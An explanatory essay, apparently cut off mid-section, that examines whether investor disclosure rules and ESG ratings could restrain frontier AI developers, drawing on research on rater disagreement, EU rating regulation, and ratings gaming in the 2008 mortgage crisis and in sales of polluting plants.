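# Could investor disclosure and ratings constrain frontier AI developers?

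## How disclosure and ratings are meant to restrain a company

Investor disclosure and company ratings use financial markets to influence how companies behave. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish facts about itself. Raters condense such facts into scores, and investors may use both to decide which companies to fund and on what terms. Governments have written disclosure rules for carbon emissions, mine accidents and computer break-ins, and a large industry sells ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Some researchers and policy groups now want to apply the same tools to AI, including to frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is an open question whether pressure from investors would reduce catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale through misuse or loss of human control.

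### Whose harm a company reports

Mandated disclosure is information that a law or regulator requires a company to publish or report. In the United States, for example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus describing its finances and main risks. An ESG rating scores a company on environmental, social and governance matters, and rating firms sell these ratings mainly to investors. A pension fund might use them to decide which oil company's shares to buy, though raters often disagree about the same company.

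Under US securities law, information is material if it is important to a reasonable investor's decision to buy, sell or vote. For example, a lawsuit that could bankrupt a drug maker is material. An externality is harm that falls on people other than the company and its owners. For example, a factory's smoke may give the neighbours asthma while the factory pays nothing towards their treatment.

The smoke is material to the factory's shareholders only if it might cost them money, because the neighbours may sue or a regulator may fine the company. If neither is likely, the harm can be very large and still be immaterial. Accountants therefore distinguish two reporting standards. Under single materiality, a company reports whatever may affect its own finances. Under double materiality, it also reports the harm it does to people and the environment, whether or not that harm costs the company money.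 For example, if a model might help somebody make a biological weapon, its developer would describe this under single materiality as a source of lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Under double materiality, it would also have to describe the possible deaths.

Companies already report under several standards that differ on this point. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* names four families as the most prominent: SASB, ISSB, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards and the Global Reporting Initiative. SASB and ISSB focus on what matters to investors, the Global Reporting Initiative focuses on a company's effects on the world, and the European standards require both. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, argues that companies need no new standard for AI, only better guidance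 on applying the existing ones. It has published draft recommendations for this, written for companies in any industry that uses AI. If it is right, the choice of standard matters a great deal, because SASB and ISSB would let a developer leave out most of the harm a catastrophe would cause.

The omission matters because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's shares are worth $500 billion and that its next model has a one in a hundred chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion. Shareholders bear at most $5 billion of that, one hundredth of the value of their shares, and everyone else bears the remaining $195 billion. An investor who knew all this but cared only about the return on those shares would still take into account at most one fortieth of the expected damage. Fuller disclosure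 cannot close this gap, because it does not come from a lack of information. A fund that owns shares in every large company is a partial exception, since a catastrophe would damage its other holdings too.

### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that financial incentives can do much to restrain AI developers. They say uncertainty about AI risk already deters large businesses from adopting AI, so a developer that can demonstrate low risk has a commercial advantage. They describe four mechanisms through which the market could reward such a developer. Insurers charge less for safer systems and can refuse to cover dangerous ones. Auditors check what companies claim. Large buyers, above all governments, can write safety conditions into their contracts, and investors examine a company before they commit money.

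All four groups need information they can compare across companies, so Tomei and colleagues treat standardised disclosure as the foundation of the scheme. They would have developers publish, among other things, how much computing power they use each quarter for safety work and for each stage of training. Developers would also report the scale, frequency and results of adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

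A simple formula carries the argument about investors. The authors write the risk-adjusted value of an investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it may vary) and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Imagine two developers, each with an expected return of 20, and set λ at 1. The careful developer's return has a standard deviation of 5, and the reckless developer's has one of 10. Investors who can see the difference will value the careful company at 15 and the reckless one at 10. Investors who cannot see it will value both alike. Disclosure thus lets the careful company raise money on better terms and win more contracts, its rivals notice, and they copy its practices. Tomei and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle, and it has a real advantage over regulation in that nobody has to enforce it.

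The argument is good where the danger is to the investor. It is weaker elsewhere, partly because, as the paper itself says, E(X) is a private return and leaves out externalities unless somebody deliberately adds them. Safety also costs money, and the cycle continues only while that cost is less than investors will pay for the added caution. If the careful developer delays a release and its expected return falls from 20 to 14, its risk-adjusted value falls to 9, and the same well-informed investors now prefer the reckless company at 10.

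There is a further difficulty in the authors' treatment of ignorance. They let risk aversion vary with I, the gap between what the company knows and what investors know:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is an investor's risk aversion under full transparency, and s determines how ignorance changes it. Ignorance makes investors too timid if s is positive and too bold if s is negative. Tomei and colleagues illustrate the two cases with values of 0.5 and −0.5. For the reckless developer above, with λ₀ at 1 and I falling from 1 to 0 as the company discloses more, timid investors raise their valuation from about 3.5 to 10, while bold investors lower theirs from about 13.9 to 10. Disclosure may therefore increase or reduce funding for a risky project, depending on whether investors were too timid or too bold beforehand. Tomei and colleagues think that risk aversion is low during periods of AI hype,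 in which case disclosure would reduce investment. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about investors' mood, not a result of the model.

The paper's historical cases have a similar limit. Owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs when insurance premiums rose, but a leaking roof mostly harms its owner. Zoom, the video-call company, hired outside security firms after criticism of its encryption, but the users at risk were its own customers, who could leave. The BP case comes closest to the problem of externalities, since the company's Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 put about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP lost 55% of its market value, and the paper credits investors with forcing fuller disclosure and a shift of spending towards renewable energy. But that pressure came after the spill, and pressure that comes only after a disaster is not much use against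 one that causes mass death.

The paper can fairly claim that investors control a very large amount of money. By its figures, hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds together manage about $33 trillion, and one per cent of that is $330 billion. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. The paper acknowledges that the two sums are not strictly comparable. An investor in a safer developer expects the money back with a profit, and the developer may spend it on training a larger model. Nor does the paper claim that markets alone can protect the public. It notes that inconsistent ESG metrics encouraged companies to comply superficially, and proposes standardisation to prevent similar "safety washing" in AI. It uses "risk" for any area of uncertainty, including energy use and data privacy, so applying its argument to catastrophe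 is a further step.

### Six links between a published fact and a safer world

For disclosure or ratings to reduce catastrophic AI risk by way of investors, six things have to happen.

1. The company reveals something true and new.
2. Raters or analysts turn it into a valid signal, meaning one that tracks the actual danger.
3. Investors act on the signal. They may sell, refuse to buy, demand a higher return or vote against the management.
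4. Their action changes the company's costs or control. Either its cost of capital rises (the return investors demand for funding it), or the people who run it lose some of their power.
5. The company changes its conduct.
6. Total risk falls instead of moving elsewhere.

Any of these steps could fail. A developer may publish a long report about tests that everybody already knew of. A rater may count a company's safety policies without checking whether anyone follows them, which encourages the company to improve its score without improving its conduct. Many investors have little freedom to respond. Revell (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds, including those in American workplace retirement plans, will come to hold shares in Anthropic over time. An index fund buys whatever is in its index. Its managers can vote the shares, but they cannot sell them over a bad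 safety report while the company stays in the index.

Even if a company changes its conduct, the world may be no safer. If one developer abandons a dangerous project, its researchers and customers may go to a rival that takes the project up, which economists call leakage. Exemptions make leakage easier. Tomei and colleagues would lighten disclosure duties for small companies, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turned a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. Their concern is reasonable, but a small company with enough computing power could then do risky work that a large one would have to report.

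The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier links have held. To use invented numbers, if each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 26% chance. At 70% per link, that falls to about 12%. The policy would therefore fail far more often than it works, even though each step is likely to succeed.

One very weak link can do as much damage as modest weakness everywhere. Suppose five links each hold 90% of the time, but the sixth, investors acting on the signal, holds only 20% of the time. The whole chain again holds about 12% of the time. If a regulator then made the company's reports perfect, raising that link from 90% to 100%, the total would rise only to 13%. Doubling the chance that investors respond would raise it to 24%. Most proposals for AI disclosure concentrate on what developers should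 publish, but better reports will add little if the weakness lies further along the chain.

Each step can work partially, so a weak response from investors might still change a company's conduct slightly. The multiplication misses this because it treats each step as either working or failing. Published facts can also have an effect without involving investors. Partnership on AI lists governments, insurers, civil society organisations and safety researchers among those who need the same information, and a regulator who reads a damaging report can act on it whatever happens to the share price. That is a reason to want disclosure, but it is not evidence that investors restrain companies.

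### What would count as a constraint

A constraint is meaningful here if it causes a company to change a decision that bears on catastrophic risk, and the change requires the company to give something up. A developer might delay a model's release until outside testers finish their work. It might adopt security strict enough to slow its own researchers, or a safety filter that turns away some paying customers. It might abandon a training run because early results look dangerous.

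A longer report does not meet this standard. A new committee or a rewritten safety framework (a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models) meets it only if it changes a decision of the kind described above. Spending figures can also be misleading, because a developer could double its reported safety spending by moving ordinary product testing into that category, without making its models any less dangerous.

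The hardest part of the test is knowing what the company would have done anyway. A developer that postpones a release because it lacks chips is not responding to investor pressure, even if it presents the delay as a safety measure. For older disclosure rules, economists can often compare the companies a rule covers with similar companies it doesn't. Any such comparison is much rougher for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers.

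### Which developers have public shareholders

As of early December 2026, only some of these companies have publicly traded shares. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has traded for years, as have Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. All three also have large advertising or retail businesses, which makes it harder to learn about the AI work alone from their share prices. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

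OpenAI is still private. It confidentially filed for a share offering in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*) but has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027. Even as a private company, it depends on investors. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reports that it loses billions of dollars a month and constantly needs new capital. Limited interest from backers led it to cut the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors can clearly change a developer's costs, but the complaints Kitson reports are about the valuation, the losses, the handling of the fundraising and the reliability of the company's financial figures, not catastrophic risk.

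Two leading Chinese developers are also still private. Moonshot has reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*) and is reportedly considering a Shanghai listing as well (Ruberry, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*). DeepSeek hopes to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. It raised $7.4 billion from outside investors in June. *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that the commercial investors accepted no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. During that time, they can respond to DeepSeek's disclosures only by declining to invest more. A state-backed fund that invested alongside them received voting rights and kept the right to sell.

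## ESG ratings: why raters disagree about the same company

By 2022 more than 140 firms worldwide produced ESG ratings, according to *Peer Group Matters* (2026), and they often rate the same company differently. If a score depends heavily on the rater, investors who act on different scores will push the company in different directions.

### How a rater builds a score

A rater first decides which topics to cover, such as water use, worker safety or corruption. For each topic it needs at least one indicator, a fact or figure used to measure it. For worker safety, it might count injuries, or it might check whether the company has a written safety policy. It then gives each topic a weight and adds up the results.

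MSCI, the rater with the largest market share, uses a more elaborate version of this procedure, which Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023) describe in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*. For most of its 37 issues, MSCI combines a score for how exposed a company is to a risk with a score for how well the company manages it. It then weights the issues by financial importance, compares the company's total with those of others in its industry, and converts the result into one of seven grades, from CCC to AAA.

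MSCI's rating follows single materiality, meaning it counts harm to outsiders only so far as that harm may cost the company money. MSCI also grades companies relative to their industry, so a company's grade can rise because its rivals got worse. If every company in an industry exposed the public to the same danger, that danger would not affect their relative grades, and the best managed of them could still earn an AAA.

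### Two raters, one company

Raters can diverge at each stage of this process, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Two raters assess the same chemical company. They use one indicator per topic and score each topic from −10 to +10, where zero is the average company.

| Topic | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water use | +6 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.3 |
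| Worker safety | +4 | 0.5 | +4 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | not covered | none | −4 | 0.2 |

Rater A's total is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, well above average. Rater B's total is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, exactly average. The 5-point gap has three sources.

- **Scope.** Only Rater B looks at lobbying, and this lowers its total by 0.8.
- **Measurement.** Both raters look at water, but A reads the company's water policy while B measures how much water the company uses. To isolate this disagreement, give both raters the same weight for water, 0.4, which is midway between their own. The gap is then 0.4 × (6 − (−4)) = 4.
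- **Weight.** The remaining 0.2 arises because the raters do not in fact use 0.4. Rater A's heavier weight on a good water score adds 0.6 to its total, and Rater B's lighter weight on a bad one adds 0.4 to its own.

If the two raters agreed on every weight, their ratings would still differ almost as much. To bring their ratings much closer, they would have to agree on what the company does with water.

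### What Berg and colleagues found

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, did this kind of calculation on real ratings from six raters: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. Their main sample is the 924 companies that all six rated in 2014.

The correlation between two raters' scores is 1 if the scores move perfectly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the 15 pairs of raters, it averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the correlation averaged 0.30. A company that Sustainalytics placed in its top tenth could score below average with another rater. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how reliably a whole group of raters agrees, was 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions.

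Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at about 0.99. Berg and colleagues calculated this figure from older data by converting letter grades to whole numbers, so it is more an illustration than a precise estimate, but the difference is very large. They give two reasons for the difference. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability that a borrower will default, whereas people disagree about what good ESG performance means. Financial reporting has also had a century to settle on common standards, while ESG reporting has several competing ones.

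To find where the disagreement came from, the authors collected all 709 indicators that the six raters used and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water, taxes and product safety. For each rater, they averaged the indicators in each category to get a category score. They then used regression to estimate the category weights that best reproduced each rater's published ratings. The estimated formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the original ratings, so the later steps use a fair approximation of what the raters do.

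On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but the shares varied considerably between pairs of raters. Measurement explained 79% of the divergence between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, which cover similar topics. For KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably share much of their data, measurement explained only 17% and scope explained 81%.

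It is safer to conclude that weights matter little than that measurement clearly matters more than scope. Sorting the indicators by the SASB standard's categories instead of the paper's own raised measurement's share of the disagreement to 60%, and measurement also ranked first in data from 2017. But with a different statistical method for the decomposition, scope mattered as much as measurement.

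Some of the measurement disagreement concerns plain facts. Raters' scores on whether the chief executive also chairs the board correlated at only 0.59, even though this is public record. The average correlation for water was 0.36. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. A rater that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts may specialise in companies rather than topics, so that a good overall impression of a company influences every score they give it. Another possible cause, which came up in their discussions with S&P Global, is that some raters will not give a good score on a question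 the company left unanswered, however well it actually performs.

### More disclosure can widen the gap

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagree more about companies that disclose more. By contrast, disclosure reduces disagreement over credit ratings and among analysts forecasting profits. If ESG raters disagreed because they lacked facts, we would expect a rule that forces companies to publish more to bring them together too.

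The study covered 5,637 companies in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics on a scale of 0 to 100. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in a given year, which averaged 12.3 points. It measured disclosure using a Bloomberg score for how much ESG information a company publishes. When a company's disclosure score rose by 15 points (one standard deviation), disagreement about it rose by about 1.4 points, or roughly 11% of the average. Environmental and social disclosures drove the result. Governance disclosures had little effect, perhaps because investors have argued about good governance for decades and settled more of the questions.

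Raters disagree more about companies that disclose more, but companies choose how much to disclose, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory in different years. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies a rule covers with the change among companies it does not cover. Disagreement increased more among the covered companies, which is consistent with the study's other results. Christensen and colleagues urge caution about this test because many of the covered companies came from a small number of countries and some of the mandates barely increased disclosure.

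They propose two mechanisms. In the simpler one, more disclosure gives raters more indicators to choose from. If a company publishes only the rate of injuries that cause people to miss work, every rater will probably use that figure. If it also publishes deaths, lost working days and compensation claims, raters may pick different figures or rank their importance differently.

The other mechanism is that raters judge disclosed figures differently. They tend to use similar rules of thumb when information is missing. If a company fails to report on something important in its industry, they mark it down, but if hardly anyone in the industry reports, they assume the company is average. Once a company publishes a figure, each rater has to decide whether it is good or bad. After the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages, for example, Thomson Reuters raised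 its environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged. The data don't show how much each mechanism contributes.

These findings don't prove that disclosure left investors worse informed. Raters who use the same rule of thumb to guess about a company that doesn't disclose will agree, but their agreement isn't very informative. Still, disagreement does seem to have drawbacks. *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About*, the American Accounting Association's summary of the 2022 version of the study, links it to more volatile share prices and a lower chance of raising outside funding. The study also found that raters disagree more about outcomes than about inputs such as policies. This is a problem for using ratings to reduce harm, because harms such as injuries are outcomes, and a safety policy may not prevent them.

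### What happens after a downgrade

Although ESG raters disagree, American funds that describe themselves as sustainable have in effect followed one of them, MSCI. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's helped to explain which shares these funds held. Once they took it into account, the other four explained nothing further.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel then examined 4,679 changes in MSCI's grades between 2013 and 2020, covering 3,665 listed US companies. They compared each company whose grade changed with companies whose grades stayed the same at that time. Sustainable funds owned 13.1% less of a company two years after a downgrade than just before it, and 17.1% more two years after an upgrade. The funds adjusted their holdings gradually, and the adjustment did not depend on how far the underlying score had moved or whether the company's practices had changed.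 The researchers infer that fund managers use the ratings mainly to comply with their funds' rules, such as a minimum average grade, rather than to learn about the companies.

Together these funds owned only $71 billion of shares in companies worth $36 trillion, or about 0.2%. They had held about 0.06% of the shares in the average downgraded company, so a 13.1% fall in their holdings amounted to less than one in every ten thousand of the company's shares.

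Share prices still responded. Over the 19 months after a downgrade, shareholders earned 3.78% less than they otherwise would have. Upgrades had a weaker and slower effect, which reached 2.62% after 22 months. Such small sales seem unlikely to have moved prices this much by themselves. The paper suggests that other investors may also have reacted, but it cannot establish the cause.

Companies responded much less. A downgrade should raise a company's cost of capital and so discourage investment, but Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant change in capital spending over the following two years. Companies didn't improve their environmental or social practices after a downgrade either. They did improve their governance, but it worsened again after an upgrade. The researchers suspect that governance reforms are the cheapest way to win back a grade. The governance result should be read with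 caution, because they measured companies' practices with MSCI's own scores, which also feed into the grade.

So the rating reached investors, and investors moved prices, but companies seem to have made few costly changes in response. Sustainable funds were very small at the time, and a larger pool of money might have had more effect. Ordinary savers do not look like an obvious source of that money. Janssen and Zhang (2025), in *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?*, surveyed 2,025 German retail investors. About two thirds claimed to own sustainable funds, but only 6% actively used ESG ratings in their decisions. In the paper's experiment, higher ratings increased investment in sustainable funds, and disagreement between raters reduced it.

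### Different questions, or errors?

Defenders of the raters can reply that much of the disagreement is legitimate because raters can measure different things. Larcker, Pomorski and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Ratings*, describe the ratings' purpose as informing the market about a company's relation to the interests of people other than its investors. MSCI, as described above, grades how well a company manages financially relevant risks. An oil company that protects its profits well while damaging the climate could deserve a low score on the first measure and a high score on the second.

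Berg and colleagues accept this defence for scope and weight. Investors care about different things, so they may benefit from raters with different priorities. The defence is less convincing for measurement. Even if reading a company's water policies and measuring its consumption answer different questions, raters publish both results as judgements on how the company handles water, and a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell which method the rater used. Different priorities also cannot explain why raters disagree about whether a company's chief executive chairs its board.

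If part of the disagreement is error, averaging several raters' scores may remove some of it. Suppose that each score is the company's true quality plus its own random error, and that quality and error each account for half of the variation in scores. Any two raters would then correlate at 0.5, close to the average that Berg and colleagues observed. A researcher who used one rater's scores to estimate how ESG quality affects share prices would find only half of the true effect, because the errors weaken the measured relationship. If the researcher averaged six raters, many of the errors would cancel, and true quality would account for about 86% of the variation in the average. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude from their work on noise that ESG scores contain a real signal, especially about the relationship with stock returns.

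That is encouraging for investors, but averaging works only if the raters' errors are independent. The rater effect shows that each rater's errors follow patterns. A mistake shared by all the raters would be worse, since an average of six scores would preserve it in full. Even an average that is informative about stock returns may not measure harm to outsiders.

### What the EU now requires of raters

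Since 2 July 2026, the European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation has made the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) the direct supervisor of raters operating in the EU. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, existing raters notify the authority, go onto a temporary list and apply for authorisation. All but small raters had to give notice by 2 August and apply by 2 November, according to the law firm Linklaters.

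The regulation's aims include improving the quality and comparability of ratings. *ESG Ratings*, a guide by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists the requirements on raters' organisation, methods and disclosure. Two sets of detailed rules followed in July, which the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) summarises in *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities*. They specify what raters must disclose to the public, their customers and the companies they rate, and how raters must separate rating from their other business.

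These duties affect divergence only indirectly. In the chemical company example, an investor who knew both methods could adjust for Rater A ignoring lobbying and Rater B giving water less weight. That would remove 1 point of the 5-point gap. The other 4 points would remain, because two raters can describe their methods fully and still give the company opposite scores on water.

Berg and colleagues want regulators to go further, by having companies report under harmonised rules and every rater map its data to a common list of categories. Christensen's results suggest that harmonised reporting could backfire if it only produced more information. It would be more likely to work if the rules also settled which figures to use and what counts as a good result. Yet Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because they think this would discourage research into better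 measures and lock in an imperfect one that companies could manipulate. Both positions are reasonable, and together they leave regulators with no quick way to make raters agree.

### Rating a hazard that has never occurred

Divergence in measurement would be the worst kind of disagreement between raters for a hazard that has never occurred. Credit raters can learn from their mistakes because some borrowers default every year. If the companies that a rater calls safe keep failing, everyone can see that its method is bad. The groups that already score AI companies on safety cannot test their scores this way, because no AI catastrophe has happened.

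Anyone can check which topics a rating covers and how it weights them, but a bad indicator is much harder to detect. Suppose one rater judges a developer by its written safety policies, another judges it by the results of adversarial tests, and they reach opposite conclusions. Further argument may favour one of them, and small accidents may offer hints, but there is no record of catastrophes to show which indicator tracks the danger. Leaving catastrophe out altogether is arguably worse, since the rating then carries no information about it, but a rater can correct that omission by adding the topic.

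Even on ordinary ESG topics, it can take many years to learn whether a rating was right. Bams and van der Kroft (2023) found that companies with high ratings often had poor actual performance, and that the improvements their ratings implied had not appeared up to 15 years later. With catastrophic AI risk, waiting for the outcome is not an acceptable way to test a rating. Agreement between raters would also be weak evidence that they are right, because they might all rely on the same wrong indicator.

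## Mortgage bonds and polluting plants: how ratings are gamed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main credit raters, unlike ESG raters, agreed almost perfectly, even about securities built from mortgages and other loans. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that ratings from Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch correlated at 0.96 or higher in its sample. Yet in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 such securities, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA, the highest grade.

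Some of this was honest error, and some was gaming, which means improving a score without improving what the score measures. Companies with polluting factories also appear to have gamed their ESG ratings by selling the factories, which is legal and common.

### How risky loans became AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a claim on the repayments from a large pool of home loans. The issuer, usually a bank, divides the claim into layers called tranches, and losses fall on the lowest tranche first. Suppose a $100 million pool has a bottom tranche of $20 million. Investors in the $80 million above it lose nothing until losses on the loans exceed $20 million, so the upper tranche can get a AAA rating even though the loans are risky. Issuers typically obtained AAA ratings for 70% to 85% of a deal.

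A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, repeats the process. Its issuer buys tranches of existing securities, pools them and divides the pool again. Many CDOs held tranches rated only BBB, yet most of the new bonds received AAA ratings. Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

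Buyers wanted AAA ratings as much as sellers did. Regulators based the capital requirements of banks and insurers partly on credit ratings, and pension funds faced limits on which grades they could buy. A fund whose rules excluded B-rated company loans could buy a AAA tranche backed by those loans and earn more interest than on a AAA corporate bond.

The issuer paid for the rating. A Senate investigation concluded that this made Moody's and S&P dependent on Wall Street firms for new business, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Griffin and Tang (2009) explain in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew what grade a design would get before they asked for one. A bank that could not agree with an agency could pay a small fee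 to end the contract and try another agency.

### Did issuers shop, or did raters give way?

Ratings shopping means asking several agencies for a rating and using the highest. If issuers do this, a bond with only one rating is suspicious, because the other agencies may have graded it lower. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this idea on about 30,000 tranches that CDOs had bought. After adjusting for a bond's age and type, they found that bonds with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Among AAA bonds, the difference between one rating and two was 13.8 points.

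The adjustment matters a great deal because, in the raw figures, agencies downgraded about 13% of the bonds with one rating and 22% of those with three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that complicated securities may have needed more ratings and been harder to rate. Over 80% of the bonds had at least two ratings, so shopping for a single lenient agency cannot explain most of the collapse.

An issuer may not need to switch agencies to get a better rating, because an agency may lower its standards to keep the customer, which is called catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches of CDOs defaulted more often if both S&P and Moody's had rated them than if only one had, which is the opposite of what pure shopping predicts. When one agency's assumptions were more lenient, the other catered to the issuer by adjusting its own rating upwards. Investors paid extra for bonds with two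 ratings, but the second rating gave them little protection. Benmelech and Dlugosz, by contrast, found fewer downgrades among AAA bonds with more ratings, but they looked mainly at the mortgage securities inside CDOs, and their data stop before most of the 2008 downgrades.

Griffin and Tang measured how far one rating agency went beyond its own model. For 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they compared the share of each deal that qualified for AAA under the model with the share the agency rated AAA. The agency adjusted this share upward in 84% of cases, and its adjustments added 12.1% of the deal on average. Deals that did badly under the model gained the most. In the bottom fifth, 42.6% of the deal qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. In the top fifth, where 85.3% already qualified, the agency added almost nothing.

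The obvious factors that could justify overruling an incomplete model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, did not explain these adjustments, and the deals that received larger ones later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed its own model and default standards.

### A good record until the rare event

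Besides being lenient, the raters used models that misjudged how likely many borrowers were to default together. The safety of a AAA tranche depends on that likelihood.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 mortgages, each has a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Suppose instead that the borrowers all depend on the same housing market, which has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of being in a national slump. Each mortgage has a 2% chance of default in a normal market and a 32% chance in a slump. The average is still 5%, but more than 20 defaults are almost certain in a slump, so the top tranche loses money about one time in ten.

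Benmelech and Dlugosz set out a simple version of the model that Moody's used, in which the correlation between two defaults is

ρ = (E(p²) − p̄²) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here p is the chance of default in whichever market occurs, p̄ is its average and E(p²) is the average of its square. If p never varied, ρ would be zero. In the example, ρ is (0.0106 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.17, so a modest correlation is enough to ruin the top tranche. Adding more mortgages does not help much, because a larger pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers but not the state of the housing market.

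A rater that wrongly assumed that mortgages default independently would look good for years. In a normal market, only about two of the 100 mortgages default, so a rater that allowed for five seems cautious. A thousand pools with the same result add little evidence that the assumption is right, because they all went through the same market.

The record followed this pattern. In 2006 Moody's downgraded 1.2% of the mortgage-backed and similar securities it rated, but 13.9% of corporate bonds. Anyone who judged the ratings by their stability would have trusted those on mortgage securities more. Downgrades of these securities rose from 986 in 2006 to 8,109 in 2007, and Moody's made another 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. The 2008 downgrades were also large, averaging 5.6 notches (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A2 to A3). Even in 2002, when Moody's downgraded 30%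 of corporate bonds, the average downgrade was only 1.8 notches.

CDOs made the problem worse because they pooled securities that carried the same risk. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, about 70% of the assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs heavily exposed to housing. The models relied on successful loans in one region to offset losses in another, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. By February 2009 financial institutions had written down $520 billion, including $218 billion on CDOs of this kind.

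Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, defended its ratings to the Senate by saying that the agency had demanded more protection each year from 2003 to 2006. By his account in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, a AAA bond backed by a 2006 pool would lose money only if more than half the mortgages defaulted and recovered only half the home's appraised value. Later evidence partly supports him. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed payments through 2013 and concluded that AAA mortgage securities "did ok" on average. Downgrades therefore overstate investors' losses on ordinary mortgage securities, as distinct from CDOs.

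But Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that rating standards for mortgage securities declined between early 2005 and mid-2007. Both accounts could be true if the loans deteriorated faster than the protection grew. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that deals with visibly riskier loans performed worse than others with the same rating. A simple model using information available at the time could have identified these deals, so the housing slump does not excuse all of the raters' mistakes.

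### Selling the dirty plant

An ESG rating can mislead even if every fact behind it is correct. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 in which companies sold a total of 1,105 polluting American plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires such plants to report their toxic chemical releases every year, whoever owns them, so the researchers could follow a plant's pollution from one owner to the next.

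Pollution did not fall after a sale. Duchin and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the sold plants with similar plants that kept their owners, and found no significant difference in the amount released or in efforts to prevent and treat waste. Pollution also did not fall at the buyers' other plants or at the sellers' remaining plants, where it might have fallen if sellers had kept the plants they could clean up and sold the rest. The tests could detect an effect of 2% to 3% of a standard deviation, but a few plants release vastly more than the others and probably make the standard deviation very large, so the tests might have missed a small improvement at a typical plant.

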